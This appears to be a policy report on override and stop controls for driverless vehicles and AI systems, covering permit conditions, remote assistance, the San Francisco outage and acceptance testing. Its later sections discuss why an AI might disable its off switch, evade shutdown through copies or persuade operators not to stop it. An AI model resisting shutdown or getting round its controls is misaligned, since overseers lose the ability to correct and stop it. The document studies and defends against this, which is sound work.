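Keolis's assurance to NHTSA shows that a general promise of control can mean very little. A permit condition is more useful if an inspector can check it on the vehicle. The table gives suggested wording for a test shuttle with an attendant and no steering wheel.

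| Feature | Too vague | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The attendant can take control | The attendant can work the stop, the horn and the driving controls from the normal position, without opening a compartment |
| Legibility | The stop button has a label | Most people who have never seen the shuttle can find and press the button within five seconds |
| Speed | The shuttle stops immediately | The shuttle stops within a stated distance of the button press, at its highest permitted speed and with a full load |
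| Safe state | The shuttle stops safely | The company names an acceptable stopping place and braking rate for each part of the route |
| Protection from accidental use | The design discourages misuse | Leaning on the panel does not trigger the stop, but one deliberate push does |

To prevent accidental presses, a raised collar around the stop button is usually better than a hinged cover, which someone has to lift before pressing the button. The collar keeps off an elbow or a bag but leaves room for a palm.

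## Remote drivers and remote assistance

When nobody from the company is aboard a test vehicle, the company's staff can intervene only over a wireless connection, as remote drivers or remote assistants. A remote assistant might tell the vehicle's software whether a blocked lane is really closed.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff only advise its trucks, which follow the advice if they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro, Motional and May Mobility described similar arrangements. Only Tesla's remote staff drove vehicles in service. Waymo had a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph but had never used it outside training.

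| | Remote driving | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The person steers and brakes | The system drives and can reject advice |
| Effect of delay | Every correction comes late | Advice may be out of date |
| Responsibility for driving | The remote driver | The system, and so the company behind it |
| If the link drops | The car loses its driver | The car loses its adviser |

### Why advice is not an override

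Remote assistance is not an override, because it usually begins only when the vehicle requests it, and the vehicle can reject the assistant's guidance. In their replies, Waymo said that its assistants do not monitor vehicles to decide when to intervene, and May Mobility said that an assistant is "incapable of overriding the vehicle".

A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one detects no problem that would trigger a request for remote assistance. Nusca (2026) reported in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several had entered an active construction closure. Waymo continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which restored a human override inside the car.

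Tesla's remote driving isn't an override either. According to Tesla's reply, staff can take control only at 2 mph or less, and only if the automated driving system grants them access. They then can't exceed 10 mph. Software assigns them to cars that need help, so they can't connect to a car whenever they like. They can free a stuck car, but they can't stop one that is about to hit a cyclist. The speed cap makes crashes less severe but doesn't prevent them. The remote operator who hit a construction barricade in Austin was driving at about 9 mph.

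An assistant can also cause harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. All seven companies said their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but that safeguard did not protect the children here, and an assistant without a stop command could not have corrected the mistake once the car was moving.

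California requires that remote staff be able to stop the vehicle. May Mobility's assistants have no access to the brakes, so the company would apparently have to give them a new control to comply. California also lets police cite the company when its car breaks a traffic law, according to the California DMV. Citing the company is fairer than blaming an assistant who may have seen the scene for only a few seconds.

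### How much delay matters

A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and the command to brake then takes time to reach the car. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected figures for the one-way delay, which was 100 to 140 milliseconds at May Mobility, 200 at Nuro, and 150 for Waymo's American staff and 250 for its staff abroad. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and 80 to return. The worst case was 500 milliseconds at May Mobility and 333 at Zoox.

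The senator's report cites a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 3.4 metres at 25 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph. A delay of 250 milliseconds each way would add half a second to a remote driver's response, which was enough to nearly double the speed of impact in the earlier example of the stopped van. Tesla, the company whose staff drive remotely, gave the senator no figure for its delay. Its 10 mph cap helps, because a car at that speed travels only 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

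The senator's office found no research that sets a safe limit on delays in remote assistance. It seems to overstate the risk from Waymo's longer delay when assistants work abroad. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the assistant's review of the request, so another tenth of a second hardly matters to a car that is waiting or still driving itself. A stronger objection to overseas staff is that they may know American roads less well. Waymo trains its assistants in the Philippines on American traffic rules but requires only a Philippine driving licence.

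### When the link drops

Waymo's cars are designed to keep driving after they lose contact until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Motional's and Nuro's are designed to bring themselves to a safe state. When the link works but nobody answers, Aurora's trucks similarly carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is a sensible addition, because the vehicle is in much the same position whether the network or the staffing has failed.

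A car often requests remote help because its software can't determine how to proceed. If the link fails at that point, the car may not be able to find a way to the kerb. Stopping immediately is simpler, but a network failure could then leave hundreds of cars in traffic lanes at once.

Pulling over can also be the wrong response. In October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo's cars are designed to pull over after a collision even if staff have not confirmed that one occurred. A permit should instead require a car that may have hit a person to stay still until somebody has checked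 around and underneath it.

### The San Francisco power cut

Remote help was sometimes slow even before San Francisco's large power cut. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reported that unexpected stops by Cruise vehicles lasted from minutes to hours. Those incidents involved individual cars or small groups, whereas the power cut affected much of a fleet at once.

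On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

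Waymo (2026) later gave the state's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's version. The timeline combines both accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
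| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for help rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
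| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stuck cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as vehicles.

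Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. During an emergency that June, dispatchers had also called the hotline five times without getting an effective response.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The hotline's earlier failure supports that view. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed that remote operations need to be regulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking.

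Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. These changes should help in another power cut, but less so after an earthquake, when cars might also meet rubble, crowds and damaged roads. Phone networks could also fail, as they did in December according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

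### How a queue builds up

Assistants who cope easily on a normal day can fall far behind when many vehicles ask for help at once. Suppose 25 assistants serve 1,000 vehicles, and 300 of those vehicles request help at the same time. If each assistant handles one request at a time and each request takes two minutes, clearing the queue takes 12 rounds, or 24 minutes.

That assumes no other vehicle asks for anything in the meantime. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

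| Illustrative case | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|
| 300 requests, 25 assistants | 24 minutes |
| The same, with 5 new requests arriving every minute | 40 minutes |
| 300 requests, 150 assistants | 4 minutes |
| 50 requests, 25 assistants | 4 minutes |

Cutting requests from 300 to 50 helps as much as hiring six times as many assistants, and costs far less if the cars can safely handle those situations without help. Waymo took this approach after the power cut. But if the change makes a car more likely to cross a junction despite uncertainty, the shorter queue comes with more risk.

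The order in which assistants answer also matters. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant might clear a car to proceed while the car in front was still waiting for an answer. A company therefore needs someone who can see the whole street and decide which car moves first.

### What regulators have learned about staffing

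Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo, citing trade secrets, at first refused to tell the commission how many cars had stopped. Waymo released the figure three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it still declined to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when it would expand its capacity to respond.

Waymo (2026) reported that in February it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The ratio on the road is probably lower because not every vehicle is in use at once. About half the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only the American staff handle collisions and other complex events.

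The ratio of vehicles to assistants is hard to interpret without knowing how often vehicles need help, which all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey. If 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, the requests would keep about 33 assistants continuously busy. If each vehicle asks once every four hours, they would occupy about eight. A team of 25 would be too small in the first case but more than large enough in the second.

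California's new reports on stopped vehicles won't fill this gap. According to the California State Assembly, a company must report how long a car was immobilised and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but only if somebody had to retrieve the car or drive it. A car that waits 20 minutes in a junction for an assistant and then drives on does not count, so most of Waymo's long stops during the power cut would have gone unreported. The commission's own measure covers stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for the data it routinely submits.

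### Police and firefighters

San Francisco's firefighters have several ways to deal with a driverless car in their path, as SFMTA describes:

1. They try to direct the car with hand signals.
2. If that fails, they contact the company through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car.
3. A company employee tries to move the car remotely.
4. If that also fails, the company may release control to the firefighters, who move it themselves.

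Every step after the hand signals depends on reaching an employee. During the power cut, the surge in requests from cars also slowed answers to the emergency hotline, so firefighters had trouble getting help as more cars got stuck. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but the city recorded at least four such incidents and believes it missed others because its staff were busy.

A better override would let firefighters release a car without waiting for the company, perhaps with a code from their own dispatcher. Without a code, some people would misuse the override. In 2023, activists immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A car without a steering wheel would also need a hand-held controller or some other way to move it.

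Even with a good release control, moving a car takes firefighters away from the fire. City officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars. A permit should therefore give the company a deadline for sending its own crew.

### What a permit should specify

A permit that relies on a remote override should first require someone to watch the vehicle and be able to stop it on their own initiative. A company testing ten cars can afford one remote person per car, just as it could afford one inside each. The following conditions matter more as the fleet grows and each person is responsible for more vehicles.

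The permit should limit the time between a car's request for help and its next safe action, and the limit should apply to the slowest responses as well as the average. California's 30-second rule for emergency calls covers only how quickly someone answers. The ambulance crew in San Francisco needed a clear road, so the permit should also limit how long a car may block the road.

The company should show that it has enough remote staff to cope when a stated share of its cars need help at the same time, while separate staff answer the emergency hotline. If it can't, it should run fewer cars. Zoox said in its reply that it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. California can already restrict a company's fleet when safety requires it, but a permit could set the limit before a problem occurs.

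The permit should limit how long a car may wait for an answer from remote staff before it must act on its own, and the limit should be the same whether the connection has failed or the staff are busy. When the time runs out, the car should leave the junction if it can do so safely and park away from railway crossings and fire stations. The company should say how it will find and remove a car that can't do this, since the car may be unable to report where it is.

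## Whether a capable AI system could defeat its override

A remote stop can fail because the link drops or nobody answers, but a capable AI system could also act to keep the stop from working. A goal that it can't achieve once it is off would be enough reason, even without a survival instinct. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 points for delivering a parcel, and there is a 20% chance that staff will stop it on the way. Its expected score is 8 points if it leaves its stop button alone and 10 if it disables the button. A robot that maximises only this score will disable the button if it can easily do so. Many other goals give the same result, because a system can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on.

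A system might defeat its override only if it can take its own shutdown into account and act to prevent it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of a system that almost certainly can do neither. The software in a self-driving car is probably similar, since it plans a path through traffic but is unlikely to plan ways to get around its staff or the wiring behind its brake pedal. AI agents that can write code and use other computers are a more serious concern. Some models have acted against shutdown mechanisms or containment during tests, including in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, though Perez notes that nobody knows how often models would do so in ordinary use.

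The robot example also assumes that the robot has only one goal. If obeying staff were worth 3 points to it, disabling the button to gain 2 points would no longer be worthwhile. Thorstad (2026) argues more generally in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that staying on may help a system with one of its goals but conflict with others, so nobody can predict whether it will resist without knowing its goals and how it weighs them.

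Some researchers have tried to avoid this difficulty by counting possible goals. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that a system is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. They then construct new situations in which most of those sets favour staying on. Thorstad replies that training also affects behaviour in new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that how a system would act under most rearrangements of its values is little evidence of how it will act with the values it has.

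These are good objections to the claim that capable systems will usually resist being stopped. But Thorstad asks whether such systems are likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and a regulator needs much less than that to justify a precaution. The regulator also has no reliable way to inspect a system's goals before a test.

### The off-switch game

Researchers have looked for ways to give a system a reason not to interfere with its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot designed to do whatever is best for a human but uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, and the human knows U. The robot can act without asking, which is worth E[U], the average of U over the possibilities it considers. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and letting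 the human allow it or press the off switch.

A human with perfect judgment allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U,0)], the average of U after zero has replaced every negative value. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U,0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0)

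Deferring to a perfect judge is thus never worse than the better of the other two choices. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot would lose 6 points by disabling the switch, because its best choice alone would be to do nothing.

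Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, deferring is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 8 = 4.6. With an error rate of e, it is worth 6 − 14e, which falls to nothing at an error rate of about 43%. Above that rate the robot does better to switch itself off. (A flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive.)

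A robot that switches itself off because it distrusts the human is useless but harmless. The greater danger comes from a robot that is confident its action is good. The table keeps the values at +10 and −20 and varies the robot's confidence.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the robot acts without asking |
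|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A system that is certain its act is good gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge, and loses something if the judge makes a mistake. But a test car that has misread a cyclist can be as confident as one that has read the scene correctly, and a safety driver most needs the override to work when the car is confident but wrong.

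Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always defer to a human. In their example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A safety driver is a far better judge than a toddler, but in the game, whether the robot defers depends on its own estimate of the human's error rate. A system that learned from a company's records of needless takeovers might estimate that rate to be quite high.

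The game is also limited to one decision, and the robot can learn what the human wants only from whether the human presses the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want can't propose useful actions.

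In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extend the game to a robot that learns from a person's choices between pairs of options. They prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will stay under supervision only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty. They also find a problem with a common way of training language models, in which people must say which of two answers is better. Someone who can't compare the answers may choose one today and the other tomorrow. The robot interprets this inconsistency as poor judgment, so it has less reason to defer.

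They accept Garber and colleagues' further objection that the guarantee can fail if the robot and the human hold different beliefs about the world. Such differences are common in remote supervision, where a car may detect something that the person watching its video feed can't see, or the person may see something the car misses.

### What a system learns from being stopped

A system that learns by trial and error may treat interruptions as part of its task. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch the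 boxes. A robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable the switch instead.

Orseau and Armstrong define a system as safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard training method, already has this property. Q-learning values each action by the best thing the system could do next, even if a person then forces it to do something else. A similar method, Sarsa, uses what the system actually does next, including anything a person forces it to do, so the system learns to avoid places where people intervene. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action the system would have chosen.

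The proof for Q-learning assumes that the designers have specified the right reward. It also assumes that the system can get from any situation to any other and tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A real car can't do this, because it can't keep learning after driving off a bridge.

The proof also requires that the button sometimes fail. If every press worked, the system might never explore the situations in which people press it. The chance that a press works must therefore start below 100% and rise towards 100% over time. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run. In that proof, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. No regulator should accept a button that fails this often on a test vehicle. A company can make every press work, but it may then lose the guarantee about what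 the system learns.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Such methods include the kind of reinforcement learning that developers commonly use on language models. Even where the guarantee holds, it is modest, because a system that expects no more interruptions has no reason either to disable its button or to protect it.

### Thornley's theorems

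Thornley asks what preferences would make a system leave its shutdown button alone. He proves three theorems that together suggest a useful system will often prefer to interfere with the button.

According to the first theorem, a system that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and a system that prefers shutdown will try to cause its own shutdown. The theorem assumes that the system has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead and cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

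The second theorem shows that such preferences are hard to avoid. Suppose a system discovers facts, and each run is short or long and yields zero to five facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the system always prefers more facts within runs of the same length, it can be neutral about at most six of these pairs. For example, if it is neutral between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. In at least 30 pairs, it prefers one of the runs, so it may care whether someone presses the button. This theorem also assumes that the system can rank any two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal.

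According to the third theorem, the more patient a system is, the more it will give up now to prevent a later shutdown. For example, a system that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today may give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown tonight. But a system usually has to be patient to be useful.

Thornley argues that if developers trained the system to dislike tampering, nobody could yet tell whether the dislike was general or strong enough. The system might have learned to avoid only the kinds of tampering it encountered in training, or it might tamper anyway when it had an unusually large amount to gain.

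Thorstad replies instead that a system might prefer to keep running only until someone asks it to stop. He compares it to his dog, which would rather eat something foul that it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. The request is evidence that a person has seen a danger, and a system that cares about people's wishes will care whether it defies them. He argues that Thornley can expect resistance after a clear warning only by assuming that the system is badly confused about what people want or largely unconcerned about it.

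That is a fair criticism of the theorems as predictions, but it is less reassuring as a basis for a testing permit, because an override is supposed to work even when the system has misread its situation. For example, a car that misclassifies a person as a shadow may also misclassify a correct stop command as a mistake.

Thornley prefers to give up the assumption that a system can rank any two outcomes. A system could then prefer to do better in a run of a given length but have no preference about how long the run lasts. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues have trained small agents to do roughly this in simple grid games, where the agents collect coins efficiently but choose the length of the game at random.

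Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. In one of his examples, an agent can extend a game from two steps to five and collect more coins, but a neutral agent does so only half the time. The loss grows with the number of coins the extra steps offer and has no upper limit. A developer might accept this during a test, when an unfinished task matters little, but probably not in a finished product.

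### Putting the stop command first

Benavoli and colleagues consider a system that gets a fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown command. Suppose the bonus is 100 points and each task is worth at most 10. Disobeying to finish one task loses more points than it gains, but disobeying to finish 11 tasks can gain 110 points, which is more than the bonus. If there is no limit on the number of tasks, no finite bonus is large enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because adding 3 or 5 points to infinity gives the same total, so the total would no longer distinguish good work from bad.

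The proposed solution is for the system to rank options first by whether they obey the command, and to consider the value of the work only to break ties, so that no amount of work can outweigh obedience. The proof assumes that how much people value obedience doesn't depend on the task, and that the system knows whether they have asked it to shut down.

Perez summarises this as a proof that an ordinary scale of value cannot encode the rule. That slightly overstates the result, since a finite bonus works if the number and value of the tasks have known limits. A test with a fixed end might meet that condition, at least in theory.

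Building a system that actually ranks its options this way is harder, and Benavoli and colleagues leave that to future work. They show that a system can easily learn the wrong lesson from examples. For instance, if the training data don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the system will learn to favour whichever outcome was more common.

Absolute priorities also cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a strict rule against killing could stop a robot from driving at all, because every journey carries some risk of killing someone. They consider a shutdown command much clearer. But a robot that put obedience above everything might spend all its time checking its radio receiver, since even a tiny improvement in its ability to obey would outrank any amount of useful work.

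Perez also describes a proposal by Vincent Conitzer to build a system whose main goal is to be switched off. A weak system could not achieve this, so it would pursue its secondary goal of doing useful work. A system capable of escaping its containment would shut itself down instead. The scheme depends on developers then stopping work on anything stronger, and the system's design cannot guarantee that they will.

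### Independence

These proposals all place the safeguard inside the system, where a regulator has little chance of confirming that it works. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the system can't alter, disable or get around. Recital 73 of the EU AI Act similarly says that a high-risk system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it can't override, and that it should respond to its human operator. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself, and the Act's "stop" button provision doesn't require the button to be independent of the AI.

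An override that passes through software the AI can change is weaker than one with its own sensor, wiring and power, even if the AI never acts against it, because a single fault can make both fail. Suppose an AI system fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and its override fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are unrelated, they coincide about once in a million hours. If one in ten of the AI's failures also disables the override, they coincide about once in 10,000 hours, or 100 times as often. They would coincide even more often if the AI deliberately disabled its override.

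The table compares four kinds of override.

| Override | How it works | What it may share with the AI | If power or the signal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical or hydraulic brake | Force from the foot reaches the brakes through a linkage or fluid | The brakes, and valves that software controls | Usually still works, though the pedal may need more force |
| Drive-by-wire pedal | A sensor reads the pedal and a computer operates the brakes | The computer, wiring and power supply | Needs a backup |
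| Network command | A message reaches a receiver in the machine | The receiver and the software that acts on the message | The command doesn't arrive, so the machine must stop by default |
| Off-switch in an AI chip | Circuits halt the chip when its authorisation runs out | The chip, but not the AI's software | The chip stops once it has used up its authorisation |

A driver can't tell the first two apart by looking at the pedal. A drive-by-wire brake can be quite independent if it has its own computer and battery, or not independent at all if the pedal only sends a request to the automated driving system. Even a hydraulic brake may depend partly on software, since an anti-lock system can release pressure while the driver is pressing the pedal. A permit should require the company to show every component between the pedal and the wheels and identify which ones the automated driving system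 can command.

The same applies to a network command. If the car's main computer receives the message and decides what to do, the command depends on the system it is supposed to stop. A separate receiver wired to the brakes would be much better. Rocket flight termination systems use a similar arrangement.

The person also needs independent information. A remote driver who sees only the car's own reconstruction of the road will not see a pedestrian the software has missed. A direct camera feed avoids this problem if the driving software can't edit it. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a record of its actions kept by a separate program on a machine the agent can't reach.

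An override that is independent of the AI system makes harmful interventions harder to prevent, because the system can't block mistaken commands. As a compromise, Germany lets the software in driverless vehicles refuse a remote supervisor's manoeuvres but not an order to stop.

### Off-switches in AI chips

The most detailed hardware proposal for AI models comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He would build thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip, each controlling some simple operation that the chip can't do without. They would work like this:

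1. A block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
2. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip that it controls.

Petrie designed the chip to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in an unknown place. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits.

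The design is much better at denying the use of chips than at stopping a model in an emergency. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so a network fault doesn't halt legitimate work. A model could then keep running for days after the authoriser decides to stop it. In a test at a single data centre, an on-site authoriser could issue licences for about a minute's work. A fault in the licensing equipment would then stop the test within about a minute, which is acceptable if the test can stop safely.

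The keys also become a target. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends backing up the keys in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use them. He designed the system mainly to resist people, such as those running a secret billion-dollar project to unlock stolen chips. A model running on the chip couldn't rewrite the circuits, but it might still influence whoever issues the licences.

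*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had earlier proposed a version that uses firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Some existing chips might be able to support it within a year, but it would be more vulnerable to physical attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that if a check is built into the chip that runs the AI, improving the check's security may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, which manufacturers have commercial reasons to resist. It suggests considering separate hardware instead.

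Separate hardware is also more practical for most tests. A company that tests a model in its own data centre knows where its chips are, so it can fit switches, beyond the model's control, that cut the chips' power or network connections. It doesn't have to wait for a new generation of chips.

### Copies and persuasion

Even a fully independent switch stops only what is connected to it. *Human Control* (2023) presents a mathematical model of shutdown that distinguishes whether a system decides to obey from whether it and any other agents it has created actually shut down. An AI agent could obey a stop command while a copy of it kept running on another company's servers.

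Before the test begins, the developer has to limit where the system can run. It can keep the model on machines with no connection to outside networks, and keep a separate list of every copy of the model and every program the model has started. Under the permit, the system should count as stopped only when everything on the list has stopped. The list may still miss a copy nobody knew about, so restricting the model's connections is the more important precaution.

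An override can also fail because the person at the switch decides not to use it, and better wiring doesn't prevent that. Thornley notes that a capable system could use misleading arguments, promises or threats to discourage people from pressing the button. A company can reduce the risk by writing down in advance what will end the test, and by giving the switch to someone who doesn't talk to the system or depend on its results. It can also let any one of several people stop the test but require two of them to agree before it restarts. This will cause some needless stops, but they do little harm during a test.

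Requiring an AI system to stop unless someone renews its authorisation offers some further protection, because the system would have to persuade a person to act rather than to do nothing. That protection is lost if renewals become automatic.

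## Testing the override before and during a trial

A company has to test both the override device and the person who operates it. Even if the AI can't interfere with the device and the operator has no stake in the results, the company may still not know whether the operator will stop the machine in time. California requires companies to test their vehicles under controlled conditions before using public roads, but it sets no pass mark for the override.

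### An acceptance procedure

A trial may begin only after the override passes an acceptance test. The steps below start with the cheapest, so that a company finds a broken switch before paying people to work long shifts.

#### Step 1: Define the hazard and the safe state

The company first lists what could go wrong and, for each case, what state the machine should end up in and how soon. For a test car on 25 mph streets, one entry might require the car to stop within 12 metres after the driver touches the brake if a pedestrian steps out. Hard braking takes about 9 metres from that speed, which leaves about a quarter of a second for the brakes to respond. For an AI agent, an entry might require that ten seconds after a stop order, no copy is running and none of its passwords work.

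The company should set these limits before testing begins. Otherwise, if a car stops in 15 metres, the testers may decide that 15 metres is good enough.

#### Step 2: Test the device alone

In the second step, a person rather than the AI drives the car to its highest permitted speed and tries each stop control, with a full load and on a wet road. Testers then disconnect the AI's computer, the main power supply and the radio receiver, one at a time. If the stop fails when the AI's computer is off, it is not independent of the AI.

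To test a remote stop, testers should also slow the connection to its longest recorded delay and then cut it. The California DMV already requires companies to describe how they tested their remote assistance against average and maximum delays.

#### Step 3: Test it with the AI running

Testers next trigger the stop while the system is accelerating, turning or changing lanes, because a shutdown during one of these maneuvers can cause a crash. On 28 October 2021, a test car run by the self-driving company Pony.ai was changing lanes in Fremont, California, when its automated driving system shut itself down. Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) attributes the shutdown to a coding error that made the system treat a rounding error as a mismatch in the car's location. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into a street sign on the median, injuring nobody.

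The shutdown was automatic, but a manual switch that did the same thing would have had the same result. Switching off the software did not bring the car to a safe state. Testers would probably have discovered this by triggering a shutdown during a lane change on a closed track.

AI agents need a harsher test, because a model might obey a stop command in a test and resist one later. Testers can replace the model with a program designed to restart itself, make copies of itself and ignore messages. An override that stops this program doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, although a capable model might still find an escape route that the testers didn't think of.

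#### Step 4: Test the people who will use it

The fourth step tests the actual operators after hours of uneventful work, because attention fades when a machine rarely needs help. A company could run ordinary four-hour shifts on a closed track and, at an unpredictable moment, make the car fail to brake for a soft dummy. Testers would record whether the operator noticed, how long they took to respond and where the car stopped.

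Operators who know that a failure is coming will watch more closely, so their test results will probably be better than on a normal day. If the operators work remotely, a company can reduce this problem by inserting a simulated failure into a normal shift, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans.

Testers should count needless takeovers too, because an operator who brakes whenever anything moves will catch every planted failure.

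#### Step 5: Repeat the tests

A stop can break after it has passed its tests. Suppose a hidden fault disables it about once a year. If the company checks it monthly, the fault will go unnoticed for half a month on average, so the stop will be out of order about 4% of the time. A daily check cuts this to about 0.14%. Pressing the button in a parked car will reveal a dead switch but not weak brakes, so the company also needs to repeat the full-speed test occasionally.

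After a software update, the company should repeat at least the third step, because the new version may handle a stop command differently. It should repeat the fourth step if the update changes how the system fails or if the company changes its staff or shifts. Drivers learn where the old software was weak and may watch for the wrong mistakes in the new one.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a stop works with probability R each time, and one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that it works n times in a row is Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with 95% confidence, testers need enough successes that a less reliable stop would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

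Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

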